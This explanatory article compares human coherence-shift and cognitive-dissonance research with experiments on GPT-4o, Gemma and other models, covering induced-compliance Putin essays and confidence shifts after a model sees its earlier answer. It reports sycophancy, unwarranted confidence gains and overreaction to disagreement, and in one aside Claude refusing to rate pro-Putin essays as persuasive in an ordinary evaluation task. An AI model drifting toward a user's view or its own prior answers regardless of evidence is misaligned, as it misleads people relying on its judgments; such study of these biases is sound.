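# How language models' stated verdicts shape their later judgments

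## Human coherence shifts and how a language model reads its own words

A language model is a computer program that writes by choosing each word to follow the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them whether a proof is correct, which job offer to take, or whether a friend was wrong to lie. Once a model has given a verdict or argued for one side, its later judgments in the same conversation often shift to fit what it said. It may become more confident of its answer without new information, or give less weight to an objection than it otherwise would. A model's *commitment* is the verdict, rating or position that it stated earlier in the text, or that the text presents as its own.

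People do something similar, and psychologists have studied it for much longer. The most relevant human pattern is the *coherence shift*, in which someone's ratings of the evidence or arguments change to fit a decision they are reaching or have already made. Models may do this for the same reasons as people, or they may only behave similarly. The difference matters to someone who, for instance, discusses a moral problem with a chatbot and wants to know whether the arguments had any influence on its second assessment of them.

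### The Quest case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 54 students in Los Angeles to judge an invented libel suit. Quest, a software company, is in financial trouble. Jack Smith, an unhappy shareholder, posts a negative message about its prospects on an electronic bulletin board for investors. The share price collapses and Quest goes bankrupt. Smith did not know that the company had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it. Quest sues, and the two sides disagree on six points:

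- whether the message was well founded;
- whether the message or bad management caused the collapse;
- whether Smith acted from spite or to protect other investors;
- whether Smith broke a company rule about giving notice;
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet;
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

Before the students had heard of Quest, they rated the same six issues on a scale from −5 to 5, in short, unconnected vignettes about other firms and people. A few minutes later they read the case, gave a verdict, and rated the issues again, this time as arguments in the lawsuit. The researchers converted all the ratings to a single score, on which 5 means full agreement with Quest and −5 means full agreement with Smith.

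The students split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith (the analysis leaves out six who changed sides partway). In the isolated ratings, students who later sided with Quest averaged 0.37 and those who later sided with Smith averaged −0.20, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Despite the nearly even split, three quarters of the students rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

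Those averages could have arisen if each student had been persuaded by a single argument, so Holyoak and Simon also checked whether students' opinions on the six points moved together. Of the 21 possible correlations among the six points and the verdict, two were significantly positive beforehand and 20 afterwards. The two analogies show the change most clearly. At first students mildly agreed with both, and their opinion of one did little to predict their opinion of the other. Afterwards the correlation was −0.65, so students who liked the newspaper comparison tended to reject the telephone one.

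These results don't yet prove that the conclusion influenced how students judged the arguments, because students may have changed their minds about the arguments first and then voted accordingly. A further experiment tested this by changing one fact. Some students read that Smith had a history of harming and libelling companies, and others read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism. With the bad history, 78% found for Quest, compared with 28% with the good history. Smith's past bears on Smith's motive, but it has little to do with whether a message caused a bankruptcy, and still less with whether the Internet resembles a newspaper. Yet the average score on the points other than motive also changed, from near zero in both groups to 0.93 with the bad history and −0.71 with the good history.

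A sceptic can answer that a shady defendant is less believable in general, which would lower belief in every factual claim Smith makes without any influence from the verdict. Holyoak and Simon compared statistical models of the two explanations, and the one in which influence runs from motive to verdict and from verdict to the other arguments fitted better. The most telling evidence would be changes of view about free speech or analogies for the Internet, which credibility cannot easily explain, but on those two points, taken singly, the difference between the groups after the verdict was not significant. Later experiments give further evidence against the credibility explanation. In one, described in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023), people chose between two jobs, so there was no witness to disbelieve. When the experimenters placed one office in a fun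 part of town, people more often chose that job, and they also changed their ratings of the salary, office size and holiday package.

People seem not to notice these shifts. When Holyoak and Simon asked students to reproduce their original ratings, the students' answers fell between those ratings and their current views. Simon and Read report the same error in a study that paid people for accurate recall.

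### Parallel constraint satisfaction

These researchers favour an explanation called *parallel constraint satisfaction*, which models thought as a network of beliefs that support or inhibit one another and settle together into the best-fitting state. Simon and Read give an example from earlier work on word recognition. A reader sees three smudged letters, of which the first and third could each be B or D and the second could be E or F. The possible letters narrow the choice to "bed", the only combination that is an English word, and recognising that word makes the reader see the first smudge as a B.

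For the lawsuit, take just four nodes: the newspaper analogy, the telephone analogy, a verdict for Quest and a verdict for Smith. Each has an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). The links below have the strengths that Holyoak and Simon used in their computer simulation: 0.10 between each analogy and the verdict it supports, −0.10 between the two analogies, and −0.20 between the two verdicts. The coherence of the network is the sum, over all linked pairs, of the two activations times the weight of the link:

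$$C = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,x_i\,x_j$$

Suppose someone accepts the Quest verdict and rejects the Smith verdict, but still thinks both analogies are good. The newspaper analogy's link with Quest adds 0.10, and the conflict between the verdicts adds 0.20. The telephone analogy subtracts 0.10 because it supports the rejected verdict, and another 0.10 because it conflicts with the newspaper analogy. The total is 0.10. If the person now rejects the telephone analogy, all four terms become positive and the total rises to 0.50, even though nothing about telephones has changed. Accepting Smith and the telephone analogy while rejecting Quest and the newspaper analogy also scores 0.50, so the network has two equally good stable states, and a small push determines which one it reaches.

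In the full simulation, the push was a slightly stronger dislike of regulating the Internet, the one opinion that predicted the students' verdicts in advance. The network ended with the Smith verdict at 0.92 and every argument for Quest rejected. Updating is partly random, so other runs of the same network end with the opposite verdict. Holyoak and Simon offer the simulation as proof that such a mechanism could produce the pattern. It does not prove that the students' minds worked this way, and the researchers chose the network's links themselves.

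### Before or after the decision

If the conclusion and the arguments settle together, the ratings should start to move before anyone has decided. Leon Festinger's older and more famous theory of *cognitive dissonance* predicts that they move later. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with another belief or with their own behaviour, and they often reduce it by changing the belief. Festinger held that people weigh their options more or less fairly until they commit to a choice, and only then feel dissonance and try to reduce it.

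Holyoak and Simon tested when the shift happens by telling some students to delay their verdicts because another judge was about to rule on a related case. While they waited, the students stated a preliminary leaning and rated the arguments. Nearly all of the shift had already happened. But stating a leaning might itself be a small commitment, in which case the ratings still came after a decision of sorts.

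Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, tried to close that loophole with three experiments on the same lawsuit. In the first, 50 students again had to wait for another judge, and half of them rated the arguments before being asked which way they leaned. The order of the questions made no difference. In the second, 125 students believed they were in a memory study and only had to remember the main ideas. The third, with 166 students, compared people who expected to judge the case with people who expected to either receive more information about it or explain the arguments to another student. Until they had given the interim ratings, the memory, receiving and explaining groups didn't know they would have to decide anything. The table gives the gap in average score between eventual Quest supporters and eventual Smith supporters.

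| What students expected to do at the interim rating | Before the case | Interim | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide, but later | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Remember the arguments | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Decide later, receive more information, or explain the case | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Between 74% and 82% of the widening came before the verdict. A control group of 25, who rated the isolated vignettes twice and never saw the lawsuit, showed no such shift, so repetition alone does not explain it.

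This is strong evidence against the idea that shifts need a public, hard-to-revoke choice, but weaker evidence about private choices. People who read about a quarrel tend to take sides whether or not anyone asks them to, and a student who was supposed to be memorising the case may have privately decided for Smith while reading it. Simon and colleagues reply that a silent opinion, which one can drop freely, is not what Festinger meant by commitment. They also quote Jack Brehm and Arthur Cohen's 1962 argument that if every change of leaning counts as a small decision, there is no sharp line between before and after a decision, and the two sides mostly have nothing left to dispute. Some movement did follow the verdict in all three experiments, but it was statistically reliable only among Smith's supporters in the later two, and for neither side in the first.

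Another weakness in the table is that the students sorted themselves into the two camps, which in the first two experiments already differed before reading the case. Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, avoided this by creating the first preference at random. Their participants chose between two risky options, such as gambles or medical treatments, and learned about them one fact at a time, with chance determining which option the first fact strongly favoured. They then rated the later facts as more favourable to that option than a control group did, by 0.41 points on a nine-point scale. This bias is modest, but self-selection cannot explain it. In another of their experiments, the bias grew when all the earlier facts stayed on the screen, apparently because rereading them strengthened the first preference.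 Final choices did not change significantly when the researchers left out the questions about which option was ahead, so those questions were probably not creating the effect.

The ratings also seem able to change when a person's preference changes. In the legal experiments of *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, participants who changed their preferred decision changed their evaluation of the facts along with it.

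### Dissonance, self-perception and induced compliance

Dissonance researchers have mostly used a different procedure, *induced compliance*, which experimenters have since applied to language models, including in essay experiments on GPT-4o. The experimenter leads someone to argue for a view and then asks for the person's own attitude. For example, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write a short essay in favour of it. In the classic result, students reminded that they are free to refuse end up more favourable to the rise than those simply told to write the essay. According to dissonance theory, the students who felt free have no excuse for what they wrote, so they feel the conflict more and ease it by changing their minds.

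Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that attitudes can shift this way without discomfort. According to his *self-perception theory*, people often infer their attitudes from their behaviour, much as an onlooker would. Someone who freely wrote in favour of the fees might conclude that they don't mind them much. Free choice matters in this theory too, because an essay written under orders is poor evidence of what its writer thinks.

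The classic result has not held up well. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people and ran the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Students who received the reminder did feel freer to refuse, but it made no detectable difference to their attitudes afterwards (an effect of −0.03 standard deviations). Writing the essay did affect attitudes. Students who had argued for the unwelcome policy under free choice were 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than students who had written about something else.

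So arguing for a position shifts people's views slightly towards it, whether or not they feel free to refuse. Both dissonance theory and Bem's theory have trouble explaining this. The essay writers did report feeling more conflicted than the others, but those who felt most conflicted were less favourable to the policy, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort caused the change. A simpler explanation that would fit the results is that people who have just spent ten minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees still have those reasons in mind when asked for their opinion. This explanation requires neither discomfort nor an inference about oneself, so it is the easiest of the three to imagine in a machine.

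### An earlier answer as text in the context

A student who has given a verdict carries it away in memory. In a language model, the place to look is the *context*: all the text the model reads before producing its next word, including its own earlier answers. Training has fixed the model's internal numbers, and an ordinary conversation does not alter them. At each step the model takes in the context and computes a score $z$ for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities,

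$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the software picks one item, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again. To save time it keeps some intermediate results from earlier steps, but these depend only on the text and the fixed numbers, so the same text would produce them again. Chatbots that seem to remember a user from last week generally do it by slipping saved notes back into the context.

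When a model makes its next judgment, it therefore reads its own earlier answer the same way it reads the user's question, as text in its context. The context may contain the verdict but not the reasoning behind it, because many current models write out long reasoning before they reply and some products then remove it.

This makes possible some experiments that psychologists cannot run on people. In the simplest, the experimenter asks the same model the same follow-up question twice, once with its first answer in the context and once with that answer deleted, as in one study of confidence in earlier answers. Deleting the answer removes whatever effect its presence had. Taking away a student's answer sheet does not do the same. The students in the Quest experiments could not accurately recall their old ratings, but their opinions had still moved.

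An experimenter can also forge an answer by writing into the model's own turn a verdict that it never gave. This avoids the self-selection problem in the Quest data, where a model that answered "guilty" was probably inclined towards "guilty" already and might have given the same later ratings without stating a verdict. If the forged verdict is chosen at random, the prior inclination is the same on average in both groups, so a difference in their average ratings can be attributed to the verdict in the text. Doing this with people takes sleight of hand. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice and went on to explain a choice they had not made. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same with a carefully reasoned verdict. With models,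 the drawback is that the forged answer may be one the model would hardly ever write, and such unusual text can make it behave unusually.

Another factor is *attribution*, meaning who is identified in the prompt as the source of an answer. Chat systems divide the context into turns, with markers that show which words are the user's and which are the model's. An experimenter can therefore keep a verdict word for word but credit it to the user or to another AI system, whereas a person who has just announced a verdict knows whose it was. Changing the attribution helps separate commitment from *sycophancy*, which is yielding to a view because the user holds or presses it, whatever its merits.

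Confidence is also easier to measure in a language model than in a person. Suppose a model must answer "guilty" or "innocent", and gives "guilty" a probability of 0.54 and "innocent" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other ways to begin. Its confidence in "guilty" over "innocent" is 0.54 / 0.90, or 60%. The experimenter can calculate this without asking the model how confident it is, so the measurement adds nothing to the context. Psychologists have to ask people, and asking may change what they want to measure. Simon and colleagues had to design around this concern when measuring preliminary leanings.

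Some companies do not release the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, so researchers have to estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final word mostly reflects what the reasoning has just concluded, and may be close to 100% even if the answer was very uncertain at the start. The probability can also differ from what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

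With a language model, an experimenter can partly settle the old argument about timing by deleting the stated verdict from the context. If the verdict causes the shift in later ratings, deleting it should remove the shift. A shift of the kind Holyoak and Simon describe, which arises while the reader takes in the case, would remain, because the case is still in the context and the model would process it the same way again.

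## Attitude change after writing an essay

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran an induced-compliance experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had it write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved towards the side it had argued, and they moved further when the researchers had told it that it could choose its side. The conversations date from October 2024, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since, so today's chatbots may behave differently.

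### The Putin essays

In their first study, Lehr and colleagues held 150 separate conversations with GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website. In 50 of them, the researchers said they were preparing materials for future research and needed an essay of about 600 words arguing that Putin was either a good or a bad leader. They told GPT-4o it could "freely choose" which, but added that they already had some anti-Putin essays and needed more pro-Putin ones. In another 50, they said they needed more anti-Putin essays instead. In the remaining 50, the control group, they asked for an essay on the normal distribution in statistics. The hint about which essay was needed comes from experiments on people, where it gets nearly everyone to write what the experimenter wants while feeling free to refuse.

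The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to give its "true perceptions" of Putin, not to base its answers on the essay. It rated him on seven-point scales for how good a leader he was, how good he was for Russia, how effective his economic policies had been, and how visionary he was. The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one rating could not affect another.

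GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 4.71 on average after writing a pro-Putin essay, 3.91 after a control essay on statistics and 3.17 after an anti-Putin essay. On this scale 3 means "slightly bad" and 5 means "slightly good", so the pro-Putin and anti-Putin averages differ by most of the distance between those two ratings. On whether Putin was good for Russia, the averages were 4.57, 3.03 and 2.44, in the same order. Every rating differed reliably from the control group's except the one for vision after a pro-Putin essay.

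Lehr and colleagues describe these effects as larger than those in experiments on people. Their measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin groups, $d$ was 3.78. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, but comparing this result with those from people is misleading because $s$ reflects a different kind of variation. It reflects how much one model's answers vary across repeats of the same question, which is usually not much, rather than how much individuals disagree about the topic. In one of the team's pilot studies, the two groups differed by 2.9 points and $d$ was 18.8 because nearly every conversation within a group produced the same rating. The shifts in scale points are a better guide, and a point and a half on a seven-point scale is still a lot for one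 short essay.

As Lehr and colleagues point out, we can't tell from this first study whether anything humanlike is going on. A language model produces text that fits the text before it, and after 600 words in praise of Putin, a favourable rating fits better than it otherwise would. They call this a "context window effect". *Carry-over* is a more specific name, because everything in a model's context can affect its answers, and the suggestion here is only that the praise or criticism affects the rating.

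### Free choice against orders

The second study was designed to distinguish carry-over from something more like human consistency. It used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half used the first study's prompts. In the other half, the researchers told GPT-4o that it "must" write a pro-Putin essay, an anti-Putin essay or an essay on the normal distribution, and added that they insisted.

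The argument for a humanlike effect depends on comparing essays where the model chose its side with essays where it was told which side to take. If only the praise or criticism in the context matters, both should have the same effect. According to the classic theories of attitude change in people, choice should make a difference, because an order gives writers an excuse for what they wrote.

Lehr and colleagues ran the conversations in sets of six, one from each group, on the same account and day, because GPT-4o had seemed to answer differently across accounts and days in their pilots. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) supports this precaution. In that study, GPT-4o at first answered "yes" 30% of the time to a trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered "yes" to the same prompt 14%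 of the time.

The table gives the average of the four ratings on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average over all conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Essay | Mean after an order | *d* | Mean after a choice | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Putin, compared with control | 0.846 | 2.01 | 1.241 | 2.75 |
| Control | −0.100 | | 0.005 | |
| Anti-Putin, compared with control | −0.913 | 1.37 | −1.081 | 1.83 |
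| Gap between pro-Putin and anti-Putin | 1.759 | 3.23 | 2.322 | 4.18 |

Choice widened the gap in ratings of Putin's overall leadership from 0.98 to 1.46 scale points, and the gap in ratings of whether he was good for Russia from 1.53 to 2.08.

Choice had a much larger effect for the pro-Putin essays (*d* = 0.98) than for the anti-Putin ones (*d* = 0.25). The anti-Putin effect was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers used only the numbers GPT-4o gave and ignored its verbal descriptions. They attribute the imbalance to ratings being slightly higher under choice in general, even in the control group. After subtracting the control averages, choice adds 0.29 in the pro-Putin direction and 0.27 in the anti-Putin direction. That correction is reasonable, but it relies on a small difference between the control groups that could easily be chance, since there is no obvious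 reason why being free to choose an angle on the normal distribution would improve opinions of Putin.

GPT-4o moved about three quarters as far when it wrote under orders as when it had a choice, whereas in the textbook account, people who write under orders change their minds little or not at all. Lehr and colleagues accept that the shift under orders may come from a second process, such as carry-over, working alongside the humanlike one. So most of the shift seen with a choice has an ordinary explanation, and the dispute is mainly about the remaining quarter.

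The textbook account is in doubt because Vaidis and colleagues found, across 39 laboratories, that reminding students of their freedom to refuse made no detectable difference to their attitudes. GPT-4o's behavior therefore fit the classic theory better than the students' did. One possible reason is that its training text includes many descriptions of the classic experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) investigates this concern for five other famous effects but not for this one.

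### What choice may have changed

Lehr and colleagues tested whether choice had an extra effect because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, and its better arguments then had more influence on its ratings. They had another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays on how highly the author seemed to think of Putin, how positive the essay was, how clear it was, and how satisfying it would be to a reader who already agreed. The differences between chosen and assigned essays were small, and adjusting for these differences reduced the extra effect of choice only from 0.56 to 0.53. The anti-Putin essays GPT-4o chose to write were even slightly milder than those it was told to write, yet it rated Putin more harshly after writing them.

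This makes essay quality an unlikely explanation, but the check is limited because Claude gave nearly every essay close to full marks for clarity, which leaves little room to detect differences. The researchers had wanted to ask how persuasive each essay was, but in an early trial Claude refused to call pro-Putin essays persuasive, so they asked how well each essay would satisfy a sympathetic reader instead. A cleaner test would be to paste the same essay under both prompts.

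Simple sycophancy doesn't explain the effect of choice either. Someone who insists on a positive essay about Putin probably likes Putin, so a model that yields to its user should rate him higher after an order than after a choice, but GPT-4o rated him higher after a choice. Sycophancy could still account for some of the shift under orders. In pilots, GPT-4o rated Putin more highly after a user called him underrated, which was one reason the researchers told it to ignore the essay. The effect of choice was clearer in the small pilot with that instruction than in the one without it.

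A more plausible alternative is that GPT-4o had learned from human writing that people who choose to defend a politician usually like that politician, while people who do so because an employer insisted may not. It could then give a higher rating after an essay it chose to write than after one it was ordered to write. This is also an effect of context, but unlike simple carry-over, it predicts that choice will matter. It resembles Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behavior, except that the model need not have any attitudes to infer.

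Lehr and colleagues therefore make an invalid inference when they reason that if choice changes the size of the effect, there must be some self that chose, at least as a point of reference. A novelist can work out that a character who volunteered to defend Putin probably admires him, without drawing on the novelist's own opinions. GPT-4o could make the same inference about the writer in its context. Lehr and colleagues do call the behaviour mimicry and deny that it is evidence of consciousness or free will, so this explanation may differ little from their "functional analog" of selfhood.

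The prompts also differed in ways other than choice. The choice prompt gave a practical reason for the request and mentioned essays on the other side, while the order included the words "I insist". In a pilot with 20 conversations per group, the researchers tried a softer alternative to the order, telling GPT-4o that they had assigned its side at random. Choice still had an extra effect of 0.52 compared with random assignment, and 0.91 compared with the order. So the insistent wording doesn't explain the whole effect, though its size depends on how the researchers removed the choice.

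In another branch of that pilot, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it had chosen freely. Even in the choice group, it often said it had not, which is reasonable given how heavily the prompt steers it. The ratings were nonetheless further apart after chosen essays. If the effect depended on the model representing its act as free, those denials should have weakened it.

The results for the four questions, taken separately, give some support to an interpretation closer to cognitive dissonance. The table shows how many scale points choice added to each essay's effect, after subtracting the control averages.

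| Question | Control rating (order, choice) | Added by choice, pro-Putin | Added by choice, anti-Putin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.72, 3.83 | +0.21 | −0.26 |
| Good for Russia | 2.86, 2.85 | +0.54 | −0.01 |
| Economic policies | 4.33, 4.35 | +0.02 | −0.30 |
| Vision | 5.11, 5.18 | +0.01 | −0.05 |

When it had not written an essay about Putin, GPT-4o rated him slightly bad for Russia, and on that question choice mattered only for the pro-Putin essays. It rated his economic policies a little above neutral, and there choice mattered only for the anti-Putin essays. In both cases, choice mattered when the essay went against GPT-4o's usual rating, which is when a person would feel dissonance. Two small pilots on the same questions showed the same pattern.

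But GPT-4o's ratings may have had no room to move in the other direction. In the pilot on Russia, nearly every conversation with an anti-Putin essay ended in a rating of 2, with or without choice. The vision ratings don't fit the pattern, because the usual rating was well above neutral and choice still made no difference to the effect of the anti-Putin essays. Dissonance also doesn't explain why an essay would move ratings that already agree with it, yet the anti-Putin essays lowered the Russia rating even when GPT-4o had no choice, an effect that carry-over would produce.

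### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reran the first study with one change. GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations, and the researchers supplied it in the user's message in others. They ran one version on the ChatGPT website and another through OpenAI's API. In a third, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text and labelled the essay as written by either the model or the user. In all three versions, the ratings of Putin followed the essay's opinion of him, regardless of who had written it.

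This is good evidence that GPT-4o's ratings could shift even if it hadn't written the essay, so the first study by Lehr and colleagues gives little reason to think that the model was being consistent with itself. Authorship could still matter, because one kind of essay might shift the ratings further than the other. The reasons for the shift could also differ. A pro-Putin essay from a user is a sign of what that user thinks, so it could produce sycophancy as well as carry-over.

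The reruns also don't test the effect of choice, because they repeat the study that included no orders. Cummins and colleagues argue against that effect on the general ground that small, seemingly arbitrary changes to a prompt, even to its formatting, can greatly change a model's output, and that these changes can be explained without assuming the model has a self. They see no reason to treat the words "freely choose" differently. This is a serious objection to a study with one main wording for each condition. With 900 conversations, the difference between those prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the study can't establish that another way of offering a choice would have the same effect. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, doesn't resolve this, because the team had already settled on its wording after 12 pilots with mixed results.

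Still, an arbitrary quirk of wording would be as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. In the main study, choice widened the gap, raising ratings after praise and lowering them after criticism, and the results with random assignment point the same way. Knowledge about how people write would explain this better than a quirk would.

Cummins and colleagues also object to treating the context window as a rival hypothesis, since any behaviour of a language model works through its context. They are right, but the same is true of carry-over, sycophancy and an imitation of human consistency, so the point can't help us choose among these explanations.

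In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that their original study described mimicry, not sentience, and deny that they treated GPT-4o as a person. They also present new data that they argue invalidate the critics' evidence. The important comparison for the dispute over authorship is between GPT-4o's shift after writing an essay and its shift after a user supplies the same essay. A larger shift after its own essay would count against Cummins and colleagues' reading, but it would not show that dissonance is the cause, because a model could also have learned that writers tend to agree with what they have written.

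Wording has made the disagreement look larger than it is. The preprint's title used "cognitive consistency", which describes a pattern of behaviour, but the title of the published *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) uses "cognitive dissonance", which in people involves a discomfort that the researchers say a language model cannot experience.

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by holding the essay fixed and varying both its stated author and whether that author had a choice, with many wordings of each condition. If choice matters as much when the author is a stranger and the model has to predict the stranger's rating, general knowledge about writers is enough to explain the effect. If choice matters only when the model is the stated author, the comparison with human self-consistency becomes more interesting.

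### Other leaders and newer models

Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that replications with essays on China's Xi Jinping and Egypt's Abdel Fattah El-Sisi confirmed the result. These were among the small pilots, and they give stronger evidence for the basic shift than for the effect of choice. With 20 conversations per group and a prompt like the one for Putin, GPT-4o rated Xi's leadership 2.2 points higher after a favourable essay than after a hostile one when told which to write, and 2.4 points higher when given a choice. The difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant.

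The researchers then asked GPT-4o, after it wrote the essay, to agree that it had or had not freely chosen its side. With this added step, the gap for Xi was 1.0 points when GPT-4o was told which side to take and 2.0 points when it had a choice. The effect of choice was significant after both favourable and unfavourable essays. For El-Sisi, with 15 essays per group, it was significant only after favourable essays.

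Compared with the earlier pilot, though, the gap after an ordered essay had halved, while the gap after a chosen essay had not grown. This is only suggestive, because the samples are small and the rating question had changed slightly. But an acknowledged order seems to have led GPT-4o to discount the essay, as one would expect from a model that treats an ordered essay as poor evidence of its writer's views.

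There seems to be no published essay experiment on a 2026 model. The nearest recent work is *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemma 2, an older Google model, to play characters in simulated psychology experiments. In one, based on a famous 1959 study, a character turns pegs on a board for half an hour and then agrees, for $5 or $200, to tell the next participant that the task was fun. Dissonance theory predicts that a character paid $5 will come to like the task more than one paid $200, because the smaller payment is less of an excuse for the lie.

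Some characters ran on Gemma 2 with extra steps that implemented a psychological theory, such as looking for and resolving conflicts among the character's beliefs. These characters changed their attitudes as the theories predict, but the researchers had adjusted the simulations until they did. The plain model, without those steps, is therefore more informative, and Matyas and colleagues report that it showed no attitude change in any of their experiments. For example, when a character had to choose between two similarly attractive products, its rating of the chosen one rose by only 0.20 points on an eight-point scale (standard error 0.14) with the plain model, compared with 1.18 to 1.55 points with the versions that implemented a theory.

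So a language model does not automatically change its attitudes to match its actions. This fits the idea that GPT-4o's large shifts came from having 600 words of one-sided argument in its context, since the peg-turning character never writes such an argument. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, because Gemma 2 is a different model and was playing a character with a personality and memories.

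Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, scored several models for "cognitive dissonance" by looking for contradictions and rationalisations in their answers to invented scenarios. They did not have a model argue for a position and then measure its attitude, so their scores are not evidence for or against the Putin results.

Newer models may well shift less. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, the order of the evidence still affected GPT-5.2's ratings of guilt, but much less than it affected GPT-4o's. Sensitivity to order is a different bias, though, and a model with less of it could still be swayed by an essay it has just written.

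## How seeing its earlier answer changes a model's confidence

A one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question contains no argument, unlike GPT-4o's essays about Putin, whose arguments could have shifted its ratings no matter who wrote them. So if a model becomes more confident in answer B just because the context shows that it chose B earlier, an argument in the text can't be the cause. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* by asking models the same questions twice, sometimes showing the first answer and sometimes hiding it.

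### The two-turn experiment

In most of the trials, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered questions about the latitudes of cities. One question was whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is (a) 16.8 or (b) 25.3. The wrong option was always 50% above or below the right one, and with that gap Gemma answered about three quarters of the questions correctly.

Gemma replied with a single letter, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option. They first divided its raw scores by 3.3, a value they had tuned on 40,000 other questions to make the probabilities roughly match its accuracy. About four in five of the answers it gave with 80% confidence should then be right.

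The researchers then gave Gemma a second prompt, which repeated the question and Gemma's reply. In half the trials, they replaced the letter in that reply with "xx" and told Gemma they had done so. The prompt also described a fictional adviser, supposedly another language model trained on the same data, and gave its accuracy as anything from 50% (chance) to 100%. The adviser's answer, which the researchers made up, agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was not shown. At the end of the prompt, the researchers told Gemma it could change its original answer and asked for a final one. Gemma answered 2,000 questions with each of the 36 versions of this second prompt.

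Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of trials when the first was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible, Gemma changed it only after the adviser disagreed. When it was hidden and the adviser gave no answer, the averages imply that Gemma switched about one time in eight, although it had received no new information.

"Changing its mind" is an odd description of those last trials, because Gemma could not see its first answer. It was answering afresh, from a slightly different prompt and with some randomness in the choice of letter. Keeping a visible answer when nothing has changed may also be sensible. The confidence scores are better evidence of a bias, because making the first answer visible added 0.21 to Gemma's confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and there is no good reason for that increase. Kumaran and colleagues call this *choice-supportive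 bias*, which is greater confidence in an option because one has chosen it, with no new evidence.

### How far should the confidence move?

The researchers compared Gemma with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a model gives its answer, B, a probability of 0.8, and then an adviser with 70% accuracy says A. If B is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If A is right, the adviser has done what it does 70% of the time. The model's confidence in B should therefore become

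$$P(B \mid \text{adviser says } A) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

So the model's confidence in B should fall, but B should remain its answer. If the adviser had said B, the same calculation would give 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. With no advice, confidence should stay at 0.8 even if the model can see its earlier "B", because it produced that letter from the question, which is still in its context. The martingale test, which looks for drift while a model reasons, relies on the same principle that confidence shouldn't move predictably without new information.

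The table applies Gemma's average errors to this one case. The actual errors varied with the starting confidence and the adviser's accuracy, so the last column is only an illustration.

| What the second prompt adds | Ideal confidence in B | With Gemma's average error |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, first answer hidden | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No advice, first answer visible | 0.80 | close to 1 |
| Agreeing advice, first answer hidden | 0.90 | 0.91 |
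| Opposing advice, first answer hidden | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The last row shows how much Gemma overreacted to disagreement. On average, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after agreeing advice. In the example, confidence should fall by 0.17 but falls by 0.43, enough to make the model abandon an answer it should have kept.

An ideal observer that starts with a confidence of 0.8 loses 0.17 when the adviser disagrees and gains only 0.10 when it agrees. So a larger reaction to disagreement isn't a bias in itself, and a model's reaction has to be compared with the ideal observer's.

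The equation also gives a simple rule for when to switch. With two options, an ideal observer keeps its answer as long as its own confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma needed far more confidence than that. With its first answer hidden, it became more likely to stay than to switch only above these levels:

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence an ideal observer needs to stay | Confidence Gemma needed |
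|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

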